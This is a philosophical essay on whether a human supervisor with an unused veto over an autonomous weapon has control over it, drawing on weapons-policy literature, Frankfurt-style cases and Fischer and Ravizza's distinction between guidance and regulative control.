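# Human control of weapons: actual guidance and the unused power to intervene

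## A supervisor who can stop an attack and never does

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Many of these weapons still have a human supervisor who can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. Whether that supervisor controls the weapon matters in practice as well as in philosophy, because many governments hold that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that even those who favour this requirement disagree about what it demands.

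In a hypothetical case, a warship's defence system detects incoming objects and fires at those that fit its criteria. Each attack by the system on one target is an engagement. When the system picks a target, an alert appears on a supervisor's console, and she has 12 seconds to veto the engagement by pressing a key. If she does nothing during this veto window, the attack goes ahead. If she has vetoed none of 50 engagements, did she control the weapon?

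Real systems work similarly. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences of this type, such as the American ship-based system Aegis. Militaries use them where missiles or rockets arrive too fast for a person to approve every shot and still defend the ship or base. Some allow much less time than twelve seconds. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes a German base-defence gun, Mantis, that can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target three kilometres away. It also quotes Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, who says the operator of an American gun used against rockets and mortars has half a second to override it. The supervisor on the invented ship has had a total of ten minutes to use the veto, over 50 alerts.

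### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons sort them by the human's place in the "loop" from detecting a target to attacking it. In Human Rights Watch's definitions, a human-in-the-loop weapon attacks only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets with no human input or interaction.

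The labels are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no attack takes place. With a human on the loop, the attack takes place, though she could have stopped it. With a human out of the loop, the attack takes place and she could not have stopped it. The ship's supervisor is on the loop, so the weapon fires if she does nothing.

Each label describes how a machine performs one task, and a machine performs many. Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a weapon "autonomous" means little until one names the function. On the ship, people wrote the firing criteria and someone switched the system on, so only the selection and attack of particular targets happen without a human decision. The label can also change with the weapon's mode. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) notes that a weapon that can work with nobody in the loop may also have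 modes that put someone in the loop or on it.

Definitions of an autonomous weapon also vary. The Pentagon's, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons with a supervising operator. Miller uses the term only for weapons that nobody can override. In 2012, Human Rights Watch treated an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Under that approach, classification depends on how effectively the supervisor can intervene, which nobody can determine from the weapon's technical design alone.

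The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, would reject the ship's arrangement outright. He ranks human control on five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects the target and a person has limited time to veto.
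5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement.

The ship is at level 4. Sharkey objects to this level partly because a short veto window leaves no time for doubt. He also argues that letting an attack proceed unless somebody objects undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. But requiring approval would not satisfy him either. He rejects level 3 because people who must approve a computer's suggestion tend to accept it, which is known as automation bias. The supervisor's record would hardly be more reassuring if she had pressed "approve" 50 times out of 50.

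Amoroso and Tamburrini, who adapted Sharkey's scale, are more permissive. They think supervision with a veto might be acceptable for weapons whose only function is to defend against objects. The ship's system seems to qualify as long as the incoming object is a missile. But an aircraft may have a crew, and Amoroso and Tamburrini group vehicles with people inside with human targets. This distinction matters at sea because the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, fires at threatening aircraft as well as missiles.

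### What a supervisor needs

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out the three usual requirements in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019): the operator must have continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so.

Awareness on the ship means knowing what the system is tracking, what else is in the air, and what state the system is in. The supervisor also needs some idea of what the weapon will do next, or she cannot tell when to step in. Time means the 12 seconds she has to notice the alert, make sense of it, decide and press the key. If she needs 13, a working key is useless. The mechanism is the key and everything between it and the launcher. Here a ship has an advantage over a distant drone, which depends on a radio link. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a crew beside its weapon can override the hardware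 directly if the software fails.

In the ICRC's view, meeting all three requirements still does not guarantee control. Operators trust the machine too much. They may lose track of its state, or come to treat it as a legitimate authority and pass their own moral responsibility on to it, an effect the ICRC calls the "moral buffer". Stopping an attack can also be dangerous, because if the supervisor vetoes an engagement against a real missile, the missile keeps coming.

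A supervisor may also have too little time to stop an attack but still be able to prevent later ones. Scharre and Horowitz concede that controllers of fast defensive systems may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to shut the system down afterwards.

The ICRC lists things a supervisor has, and she could have all of them without paying attention to the attack. Other lists require something she does. Sharkey wants "active cognitive participation in the attack", and Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, ask for "informed, conscious decisions" about the use of weapons. The difference between having a veto and making a judgement recurs throughout the subject, including in the wording that diplomats have fought over.

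### Four supervisors with one record

The ship's log contains 50 engagements and no veto. At least four different facts could lie behind it.

She may have checked the object's speed, height and identification signal each time an alert came up, and left the key alone because she concluded that the object was hostile. In that case she made 50 decisions, and the log recorded none of them.

Or she watched the screen for anything odd, ready to act, and saw nothing odd. If an airliner's signal had come up, she would have pressed the key at once. But she formed no view about any particular target; she let the system run because nothing gave her a reason to stop it.

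Or she was not attending. Perhaps the system had been right 20 times in a row and she had stopped looking.

Another possibility is that the veto would not have worked. A cable might have come loose, or the display might have counted down from 12 seconds when the missile could be recalled only in the first eight. Because this explanation concerns the equipment, it can be true alongside any of the others. She might have judged all 50 attacks very carefully even though her veto key did nothing.

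Some real arrangements fall between these cases. Miller divides on-the-loop weapons into three kinds. With the first, the people involved have the time and information to reach a considered judgement on every attack. The second faces too many attackers for a human to deal with one by one, but the operator can halt the whole process at any point, and Miller does not require a separate judgement on each target. The third faces a single attacker with civilians close by. Someone could physically override it, but nobody could make a reliable judgement about whether to do so in the time available. If 12 seconds is too short for such a judgement, the ship's key still works, but it doesn't let her act on a reliable judgement.

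The log is the same in every case. Judging how far a long run without vetoes supports one explanation over another requires experiments on people who monitor automation. Even if all the facts were known, people would disagree about which of these supervisors had control, because they disagree about what control is.

On one view, a person controls an attack if it actually came about through her own response to reasons. On a rival view, she controls it if she could have made things go otherwise, whether or not she ever did. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call these guidance control and regulative control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of weapons on guidance control. They deny that being in the loop is enough, because they do not think a person in the loop controls much if her whole job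 is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

The answers differ most clearly for the supervisor who watched, ready to act. She could have stopped any of the 50 attacks, so she was in control throughout if control depends on what she could have done. But the same 50 attacks would have happened by the same process if she had not been on the ship. The supervisor who judged each attack has a better claim to have played a part, since her verdict decided whether each one went ahead. (A critic can reply that the weapon would have fired without her too.) If the supervisor's key was dead, she could not have changed anything, however carefully she looked. The inattentive supervisor is a difficult case for the test of what a person could have done, because her key worked but she could hardly have responded to an alert she had not seen.

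### What the control is for

Some of this disagreement eases when we ask why people want a human involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report three main objections to autonomous weapons: that machines will not draw the distinctions the laws of war require, that it is wrong in itself to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, and that there may be nobody to hold responsible after a wrongful killing. Amoroso and Tamburrini turn much the same concerns into jobs for the human, who should prevent wrongful attacks, be answerable for what the weapon does, and ensure that decisions over life come from a moral agent. They want the human to do all three, but a supervisor who never uses a veto can do one of these jobs without doing another.

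A supervisor protects against wrong attacks if she would have caught a mistake and stopped it in time. If all 50 targets were the right ones, she did nothing wrong by never using the veto. The supervisor who watched ready to act protects against wrong attacks as well as the one who judged every attack, provided she would have noticed the same errors. A supervisor can't provide this protection if she isn't paying attention or if her key doesn't work.

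In Miller's mass-attack case, an operator who can override the weapon is morally responsible if she fails to do so when she should. That includes a supervisor who had a working key but wasn't paying attention. She can be blamed even though she protected no one, which should worry anyone who installs a supervisor mainly to have someone accountable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it is unfair, and hard to enforce in court, to hold people responsible when they lack the knowledge, capacity and opportunity that control requires. A supervisor has a good defence if her key didn't work or if 12 seconds was too little time for anyone to intervene. The people who gave her that console may not have one, because Miller holds operators and the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon jointly responsible for its use.

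The remaining purpose is to have a person make the decision to kill, and a supervisor who only watches, ready to act, seems to serve this purpose least well. Scharre and Horowitz say that the controllers of existing defensive systems can halt the weapon but make no positive decision to engage a specific target. This hardly matters when the targets are missiles, because no one dies in the engagement. But suppose the thirty-seventh target was an aircraft with a crew. The supervisor who judged each attack considered that aircraft before letting the attack proceed. The supervisor who watched ready to act never considered the crew, because she had only a general intention to let the system run unless something looked wrong.

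One could reply that the commander made the decision when he switched the system on. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this kind of argument only where the weapon's area and running time are limited so tightly that each choice of target can be reliably traced to a person. A commander who activates the system for two minutes against aircraft already on his radar probably meets that test. If he leaves it running for a six-week patrol, he has decided that the ship will defend itself, but it is hard to see how he has decided anything about the crew of any particular aircraft.

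## Frankfurt's Jones and Black: the intervener who never acts

If a supervisor watches a weapon, ready to veto its attacks, but never needs to, every attack happens as it would have without her. Philosophers have argued for over half a century about Black, a man in much the same position. Harry Frankfurt (1969) invented him in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to answer the question of whether people can be responsible for something they could not have avoided doing.

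### The principle and the counterexample

Before 1969 most philosophers assumed that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. Frankfurt named this the principle of alternate possibilities.

The principle fits well with how we ordinarily blame people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. We blame Kurt until we learn that a bully coerced him or that someone brainwashed him. The philosopher David Widerker also gives a moral argument for the principle. When we blame someone, we think he should have acted differently, and if he had no alternative, he can fairly ask what he should have done instead. We have no good answer for someone who coughs through a lecture because a bug flew into his mouth.

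Suppose determinism is true, so that the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Then perhaps nobody can ever do otherwise, and if responsibility requires being able to do otherwise, nobody is responsible for anything.

Frankfurt thought the principle confused circumstances that make an action unavoidable with circumstances that lead a person to do it. A serious threat usually does both. To separate the two, he describes three cases in which a man has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with terrible consequences unless he does it. The first man is so stubborn that no threat would have moved him. The second panics, forgets his own decision and obeys out of fear. The third would have given in to the threat if he had not already decided to act, but he acts for the reasons he had before it arrived. Frankfurt holds the third man fully responsible,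 since the threat played no part in what he did.

A defender of the principle can answer that this man did have an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Black's job in the argument is to remove that escape. The case runs as follows:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but he would rather not show his hand.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is going to decide.
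3. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide on anything else, Black makes him decide and act as Black wishes. Readers may pick the means: a threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct interference with Jones's brain.
4. Jones, for reasons of his own, decides to do exactly what Black wants, and does it. Black does nothing.

Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. Yet it seems clear to Frankfurt that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed. If Frankfurt is right about both, the principle is false.

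Philosophers call Black a counterfactual intervener because he would step in if events took another course, but in fact does nothing. Much of the later debate uses a version by John Martin Fischer, in which Black is a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him choose the Republican. Jones votes Republican on his own, so the device only monitors him.

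### Why Black has to stay idle

If Black intervened, he would control what Jones did, and few people would blame Jones for it. So the argument works only if Black removes every alternative without affecting anything Jones actually thinks or does.

Frankfurt defends his verdict by imagining the same story without Black. Jones would still deliberate, decide and act as he did, for the same reasons. In Frankfurt's words, "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence". Black's readiness to intervene explains nothing about why Jones acted, and Frankfurt sees no reason to give it any weight when we judge Jones for acting. That judgment should depend on the actual sequence, the chain of events that led to the outcome. Frankfurt proposes replacing the old principle with a weaker one, on which people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because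 they could not have done otherwise. This principle does not excuse Jones, because he would have acted the same way even with every alternative open.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) discusses a version in which Jones poisons Smith, and criticises an earlier analysis built on the equation SD = JP ∨ B, which says that Smith dies (SD) if Jones poisons him (JP) or if Black carries out his plan (B). Black's plan is conditional, so the story also needs the equation B = ¬JP, which says that Black acts exactly when Jones does not. Together, these equations imply that Smith dies whatever Jones does. But in the actual sequence JP is true and B is false, so the poisoning alone causes Smith's death. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, describes his own version as pre-emptive overdetermination. A backup is in place that would have been enough to produce the result, but Jones's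 own decision produces it first.

Black does not have to be a person, either. Frankfurt allows a machine, or even blind natural forces, to play the part. The argument requires only that Black would have acted and did not.

### Did Jones have an alternative after all?

Most critics accept that Jones is responsible but deny that Black has taken away all his alternatives. In the simplest version of this reply, Jones could at least have felt an inclination to vote for the Democrat, which is the sign Black is watching for. Fischer calls such remaining alternatives "flickers of freedom". The philosopher Margery Naylor found a more promising one in the fact that Jones could have failed to vote Republican *on his own*. If he had wavered, he would still have voted Republican, but Black would have made him do it.

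Fischer answers that these flickers are too feeble to explain anything. If Black steps in, Jones does not choose at all; something happens to him. It is hard to see how the possibility of being overridden could make Jones responsible for what he did on his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the flicker have two replies. The flicker may matter only as a sign that nothing determined Jones's choice. Or perhaps Jones, when overridden, still refrains from making his own choice, and refraining is a kind of doing. The second reply stretches the meaning of "refrain", because a man whose brain a device has seized before he could choose has not refrained from voting Republican in the way that an honest man refrains from stealing.

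Robert Kane, Widerker and Carl Ginet pressed a more damaging objection, that the case fails to describe a responsible person without alternatives. Black needs some prior sign of what Jones will decide. Frankfurt had suggested that Jones's face always twitches when he is about to decide one way and never when he is about to decide the other. If the sign guarantees the decision, an earlier event had already settled what Jones would choose, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could have shown the reassuring sign and then chosen the other way while Black did nothing, so Jones had a substantial alternative.

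In one reply, Fischer accepts the version in which the sign settles the choice. Even if Jones is not responsible in that version, Black is not the reason, because he never interfered with him. So the thing that removed Jones's alternatives is not what excuses him.

Alfred Mele and David Robb try to do without a sign that predicts the decision. *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case* (Ginet and Palmer 2010) describes their case, in which two processes run in a person at the same time. One is his own deliberation, which nothing determines. The other would cause the same decision at the same moment if he did not make it on his own. He does make it on his own, yet he could not have decided otherwise. Sceptics worry that if the second process has closed every other route his brain might have taken, the case begins to look like determinism again.

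Derk Pereboom keeps the sign but describes a case in which it never appears. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Only a strong moral reason could change his mind. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him, and even if one did, he might cheat anyway. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe cheat if it senses a moral reason of that strength. None occurs to him, and he cheats. The sign would have been the moral reason, so no sign in the actual sequence fixes Joe's choice. Yet he could not have chosen to be honest, because he would have had to think of the moral reason first, and the device would then have made him cheat.

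Ginet and others object that Joe could at least have avoided deciding at the instant he did, because he might have been thinking about a moral reason then. *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing* defends Pereboom's approach against this objection. The ability to avoid deciding at that instant does seem a slight basis for responsibility, since we blame Joe for cheating on his taxes and hardly at all for doing so at one moment rather than a second later.

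### The coin that never lands tails

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks both sides overestimate Black's power over Jones. She accepts that a man can be responsible for an action he could not have avoided. John Wilkes Booth would still be responsible for killing Lincoln if someone had been waiting to force him to do it. But she argues that Booth could still have *chosen* differently, and that no version of Black removes that ability.

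She begins by separating two ways Black might work. He could wait for Jones to make a first wrong move, even a mental one, and then stop him from going further. She calls this conditional intervention, and the idea is older than Frankfurt's example. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room with a person he longs to see. He wakes and stays gladly. The lock would have stopped him if he had tried to leave, but he was free to try. Jones is also free to try, however fast Black reacts.

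Frankfurt's own Black, by contrast, would intervene in response to an earlier sign, before Jones has begun to choose anything. Nearly everyone has assumed that this does remove all of Jones's alternatives. Vihvelin answers that assumption with a story about a bet.

Suppose a woman always bets heads on a fair coin that is tossed in the evening. Her friend Black can somehow tell in the morning how the coin will land if he leaves it alone. If he foresees tails, he tampers with the coin by noon so that it must land heads; otherwise he does nothing. One evening the coin lands heads, and Black has not touched it. Did she win fairly?

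Vihvelin argues that the coin could have landed tails on this toss, even though it will never land tails while Black is around and her opponent would be crazy to go on playing. Black did nothing to the coin, so its chances were the same as if he had never been born. To conclude that it could not have landed tails is to infer what has to happen from what always happens, which she regards as the fatalist's mistake. Jones is in the same position as the coin. Whenever Black leaves him alone, he could have chosen otherwise but doesn't.

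Michael Fara reaches a similar view by comparing abilities with dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it will not break if someone drops the box. The foam masks the fragility without removing it. On Fara's view, Black masks Jones's ability to choose otherwise in much the same way, so Jones keeps the ability and the case does not refute the principle.

Randolph Clarke grants much of this but denies that it settles anything. Jones keeps a general capacity to choose the Democrat, but the old principle seemed to require that he be able to do so there and then, with Black in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap with a man stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. He can drive in the sense that he has not forgotten how, but in another sense he plainly can't. Ann Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, draws a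 similar line between global and local abilities, and reached many of Clarke's conclusions before she had seen his paper. Their point seems right about Fara's glass, because learning that it is fragile doesn't help a person who needs it to break right now. It is less obviously right about Vihvelin's coin, because there was no foam on the night in question.

These disputes are unresolved, but they are all about Jones. Nobody in them thinks that Black, who stayed idle, contributed to the vote. Vihvelin relies on his idleness even more heavily than Frankfurt does, since her whole case is that a man who did nothing to the coin made no difference to the toss. So an argument that needs only the premise that an idle Black contributes nothing can be made before the free-will debate is settled.

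### The supervisor in Black's place

The weapon corresponds to Jones and its supervisor to Black. Just as Jones acts for his own reasons, the ship's system selects a target by its own criteria, which are speed, height, bearing and the absence of a friendly signal. Like Black, the non-intervening supervisor would step in if things went the wrong way, but in 50 engagements she never has.

If Frankfurt removes Black from the case, Jones still acts as he did. Similarly, the same 50 attacks would have followed if she had not been on the ship. If Black contributes nothing to what Jones does, she seems to have contributed nothing to what the weapon did.

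The conclusion applies even to the supervisor who studied every target and concluded each time that it was hostile. Black also studies Jones closely, decides he doesn't need to step in, and does nothing, yet we don't credit him with the vote. It would be odd to treat the supervisor's 50 silent judgments differently unless something in her situation is different.

Some of the trouble with Black disappears when a weapon takes Jones's place. The dilemma about the prior sign matters only to people who think Jones must be free of determining causes to be responsible. No one requires that of a missile system, whose software can lead by fixed steps from a radar return to a launch while she does nothing. But four differences between the ship and Frankfurt's story might mean that the conclusion doesn't apply to her.

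Jones is fully responsible for his vote, which is partly why Black's idleness doesn't bother us. A weapon is not a moral agent and cannot be responsible for what it does, so if its supervisor contributed nothing either, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Miller, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), suggests that collective responsibility may help to close this "responsibility gap".

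The gap gives us a strong motive for finding that somebody was in control, but it is not evidence that she was. The subtraction never depended on Jones being a moral agent. In Vihvelin's example, a coin is responsible for nothing, and an idle Black still makes no difference to how it lands. So this difference does not weaken the conclusion about what she contributed. If anything, it is a reason not to blame her just because there is no one better to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026), which concerns people overseeing drones, holds that an overseer is responsible for a crash only if she understands why it happened and how to prevent it, and also caused or contributed to it. Restricting what the overseer may do weakens the causal link. In extreme cases, the paper warns, she is there as a scapegoat.

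**Black can bring about the outcome, whereas a veto can only prevent it.** This difference weakens the conclusion. Let A stand for the attack, W for the weapon's selecting a target and proceeding against it, and V for the veto. If her key works, A = W ∧ ¬V, meaning that the attack happens if the weapon proceeds and she does not veto it. The poisoning case had "or" in place of "and", so Smith would still have died if Black had acted, but her veto would have prevented the attack.

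We can therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if the person had been absent, or if he had been present but acted differently. These comparisons are easy to confuse in Black's case because Smith dies either way. For the supervisor, they give different results. All 50 attacks would still have happened if she had been absent, but given that she was at the console, each one depended on her leaving the key alone.

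That gives the supervisor who judged every target something that Black lacks. Her verdict settled whether the key stayed up, and an attack hung on the key. One can say of her that the attack went ahead partly because she found the target hostile. The supervisor who watched for anything odd has a thinner claim, since she reached no such finding. For the one who had stopped looking, the dependence is still there, but no reason to do with the target lay behind it. (If the key is dead, V drops out of the equation and so does the dependence.)

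However, an attack can depend on a person's inaction without that person controlling it. Each attack also depended on the ship's electrician not cutting the power to the launcher, and nobody would say that he controlled it. Unlike him, she has the job of stopping attacks, which is a good reason to hold her to account for failing to stop one. It is harder to say whether having that job also means she controls an attack when she correctly decides to do nothing. That depends on how we understand omissions in general.

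A veto is also weaker than Black's power in one respect, because Black can secure the result he wants, while the supervisor can only rule out an attack. If the system fails to respond to a missile that is about to hit the ship, she can't use her key to make it fire.

By stipulation, Black always sees what Jones will decide, and his methods always work. In the coin story, the same reliability fixes the game as a whole. Each untouched toss is fair, but over any number of evenings the coin will never land tails. A perfect supervisor would fix the weapon's record in the same way. She would contribute nothing to the attacks on proper targets, but she would guarantee that the weapon never hit an improper one, which is much of what people want from supervision.

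A real supervisor cannot guarantee that every wrong attack will be stopped. Suppose that the system picks a wrong target once in 100 engagements. If she catches nine out of ten wrong targets, one wrong attack gets through in every 1,000 engagements. If she catches half, it is one in 200, and if she has stopped looking, it is one in 100. She is also a conditional intervener in Vihvelin's sense, since the alert appears only once the weapon has selected a target. Unlike Black, who can go home at noon, she has to be alert for every engagement.

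The conclusion holds even though the supervisor is fallible. Her fallibility removes the one benefit that an idle Black provides, or makes it only probable, and she still contributes no more to the proper attacks than before. It also allows a kind of failure that cannot occur in Frankfurt's story, where Black's idleness is always correct. A supervisor may fail to act when she should, and her inaction then helps to explain why a wrong attack took place.

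Supervisors have often activated the weapon themselves, whereas Black did not create Jones or send him to the polling station. Without such a supervisor there would be no attacks, so even by the subtraction test she is part of the actual sequence.

Philosophers who defend the principle of alternate possibilities already appeal to earlier choices of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tom, who turns violent when drunk and could not help punching someone. We blame him because he could have stayed sober. These defenders call this tracing, and it would apply to a supervisor who had no realistic chance of stopping a particular attack but could have chosen not to start the weapon.

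In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) base their account of overseeing AI agents on such earlier choices. Their example is a program that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of what a supervisor of automation does: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. The more a machine does on its own, the less monitoring and intervening can achieve, and the more depends on what the person does before and after. In their view, someone who sets the rules in advance is answerable for what the agent then does, even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

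Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, similarly argues that setting a weapon's operational limits and targeting parameters before use can preserve clear lines of responsibility and control, even when nobody oversees the weapon while it runs.

If that is right, the conclusion fails for anyone who configured and activated the weapon, because she did contribute to the attacks, perhaps a great deal. But she contributed through those actions, and she would have contributed just as much on a ship with no veto key.

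Actual guidance and the power to intervene can easily belong to different people. Suppose an officer sets the firing criteria at eight in the evening, switches the system on, and hands over the console at midnight. At three in the morning the weapon attacks. The officer is asleep and cannot stop the attack, but his decisions led to it. His relief is awake with her hand near the key, but she played no part in switching the weapon on, just as Black played no part in what Jones did.

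## The driving instructor and the coasting driver: two kinds of control

Most people who control something can also change what it does. A driver alone in a working car steers it to the right and could have steered it to the left, so we seldom need to ask which of these facts puts her in control. On the ship, one officer's decisions had led to the attack, but he was asleep and only his relief could stop it. Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) separates these two kinds of control in a more familiar setting.

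Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She wants to turn right, so she signals, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner. Her instructor is happy with that. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, he would have taken over and made the car go right. She doesn't, so he never touches his controls.

Sally has guidance control of the car because she actually guides it. She lacks regulative control, the power to guide it differently, because the car would have gone right whatever she tried. If she had been alone in an ordinary car, she would have had both. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, describes this as the difference between controlling a car and having control *over* it.

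Fischer tells the story about himself, and his main version has no instructor. The steering is broken so that if he tried to go any other way, the car would still turn right, along exactly the path it actually takes. He only tries to turn right, so the fault never affects the car's path.

The fault and the instructor each leave Sally only one way to go, but nobody would say that the fault controls the car. Any control the instructor has must therefore come from more than closing off Sally's alternatives. Unlike the fault, he can choose. He is determined to go right, but he could change his mind at the corner, take the wheel and go left. That gives him regulative control. He has no guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, because the car goes round the corner through Sally's decisions and none of his.

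In many real teaching cars, the instructor has only a second brake pedal. Such an instructor could stop Sally's turn but couldn't make one for her, so his control is very similar to that of the ship's supervisor.

### What guidance control requires

A sleepwalker could turn the wheel without having guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza require that the action come from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons, and that the mechanism be the agent's own. By "mechanism" they mean whatever process actually leads to the action, such as careful deliberation, a habit or an irresistible urge.

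To respond to a reason, a person has to recognise it and then act on it. Fischer distinguishes three strengths of responsiveness by how much recognition and action they require. Suppose a man drives home after four drinks, knowing that he should call a taxi. His mechanism would be *strongly* responsive if, given sufficient reason to do otherwise, he would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and do otherwise. His mechanism isn't strongly responsive, because he had sufficient reason to leave the car and drove anyway. The same is true of anyone who knowingly does wrong, so if responsibility required strong responsiveness, none of them would be responsible.

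A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible scenario, under the same laws of nature, in which it operates, the agent has a reason to do otherwise, and he does otherwise for that reason. This condition is too weak, because a drunk man who would leave his car only if the taxi were purple might meet it, though he seems to have no grasp of what counts against drunk driving.

*Moderate* responsiveness requires the agent to recognise reasons in a regular pattern that makes at least minimal sense, but he needs to act on only one of them in one possible scenario. The drunk driver qualifies if he can see that an icy road, a child in the back seat and a police checkpoint are all reasons to take the taxi, and would take it on seeing the checkpoint. If the mechanism is also his own, he has guidance control of his drive home, and we can blame him for it.

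Fischer and Ravizza think a single reaction is enough because reactivity is all of a piece, so a mechanism that reacts to one incentive can react to any. Phobias make this hard to believe. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain, Fischer and Ravizza mean to excuse an agoraphobic who sees that he should go into the street to help someone but whose fear makes that extremely difficult. Alfred Mele described an agoraphobic who has not left home for years and would not go even to his daughter's wedding next door, but who would run outside if the house caught fire. His reaction to that one incentive hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding.

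The ownership requirement, that the mechanism be the agent's own, deals with cases where someone has tampered with the agent's mind. A brainwasher might implant a mechanism that responds to reasons, but we would hesitate to hold the victim responsible for the results. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the agent to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. This means that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for those effects, and that she holds both views because her evidence supports them.

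A person can take responsibility for a bad mechanism as well as a good one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She has to answer for the result because she chose to rely on chance.

### Holding the mechanism fixed

To find out whether Sally responds to reasons, we have to imagine that she has a reason to turn left. Suppose she sees a fallen tree across the road on the right. Her instructor, who hasn't noticed it, would grab the wheel as soon as she began to turn left, and the car would go right. Does that mean Sally doesn't respond to reasons?

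Fischer would say no, because the instructor's intervention would replace the process we are asking about. We have to hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated, which was Sally's ordinary deliberation, and vary only the reasons. Given the tree, that deliberation would have led her to steer left, so she passes.

The path of the car needs a further step, since it depends on more than Sally's body. Fischer gives a definition for outcomes of this sort. Suppose that mechanism M leads an agent to move in way B, and that this movement causes consequence C through process P. The sequence is responsive if there is some other movement, B*, for which both of these hold:

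1. In some possible scenario an M-type mechanism operates, the agent has reason to move in way B*, and she does so.
2. If she moved in way B*, a P-type process took place, and every "triggering event" that did not actually occur stayed absent, then C would not happen.

A triggering event is any event that would start a chain of causes leading to C. For Sally, B is turning the wheel to the right, B* is turning it to the left, and C is the car's going right. The instructor's seizing the wheel would be a triggering event. He did not seize it, so we leave that event out when we ask what would have happened if Sally had turned the wheel left. The car would then have gone left. Sally therefore has guidance control of the car's path, although she could not have altered it. Fischer offers the definition as an approximation and assumes that Sally also recognises a suitable range of reasons.

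We leave the instructor out, even though he is sitting in the car, because we want to learn how the car came to go right and he played no part in that. If we imagined him grabbing the wheel, we would be studying a different drive.

It is harder to say when two mechanisms are of the same kind. Fischer admits he has no explicit criterion and relies on clear cases, such as the difference between deliberating and being overwhelmed by an irresistible urge. He adds that if we are unsure whether a person is responsible in just those cases where we are unsure about the mechanism, his theory is only as vague as its subject. That is fair enough in philosophy, but it would be less useful to an accident investigator, who has to reach a finding.

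### The driver who never touches the wheel

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt describes a driver who does even less than Sally, because his car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. He is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never adjust it. Frankfurt holds that the driver is still guiding the car, because he is prepared to step in and is well enough placed to succeed. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci concludes that this kind of guidance can be passive, meaning that the agent doesn't have to do anything but must be able to intervene.

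Frankfurt wanted to distinguish a person's actions from things that merely happen to her body. He looked at how the person relates to a movement while it is under way, whereas the dominant view held that a movement is an action if the right beliefs and desires cause it. He calls behaviour purposive when something would correct it if other forces pushed it off course, and when the explanation of that correction is separate from the explanation of the disturbance. Water flowing round a boulder seems to fail the second condition, because the current that carried it to the boulder also carries it round.

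Purposive movement is not always action. Carter reports that Frankfurt contrasts action with the dilation of a pupil as the light fades. The dilation has a purpose, but the person does not guide it.

Whether the driver is guiding the car depends both on his being prepared to intervene and on his being able to. If he falls asleep at the top of the hill, the car may roll along the same path with the wheel still in his reach, but he is no longer prepared to intervene. If he is awake but the steering has locked and the brakes have failed, he is prepared to intervene but can't. We wouldn't say that he is guiding the car in either case.

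Sally's instructor blurs the distinction, because he is also prepared and in position. He likes where the car is going, he is ready to act, and his controls work. If that is enough for guidance, he is guiding the car along with Sally. Di Nucci suggests much the same about Black, who watched Jones and never had to act. He thinks that, on Frankfurt's own account of action, Black takes part in what happens even while he is idle. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that we could remove Black from the story and lose nothing that matters.

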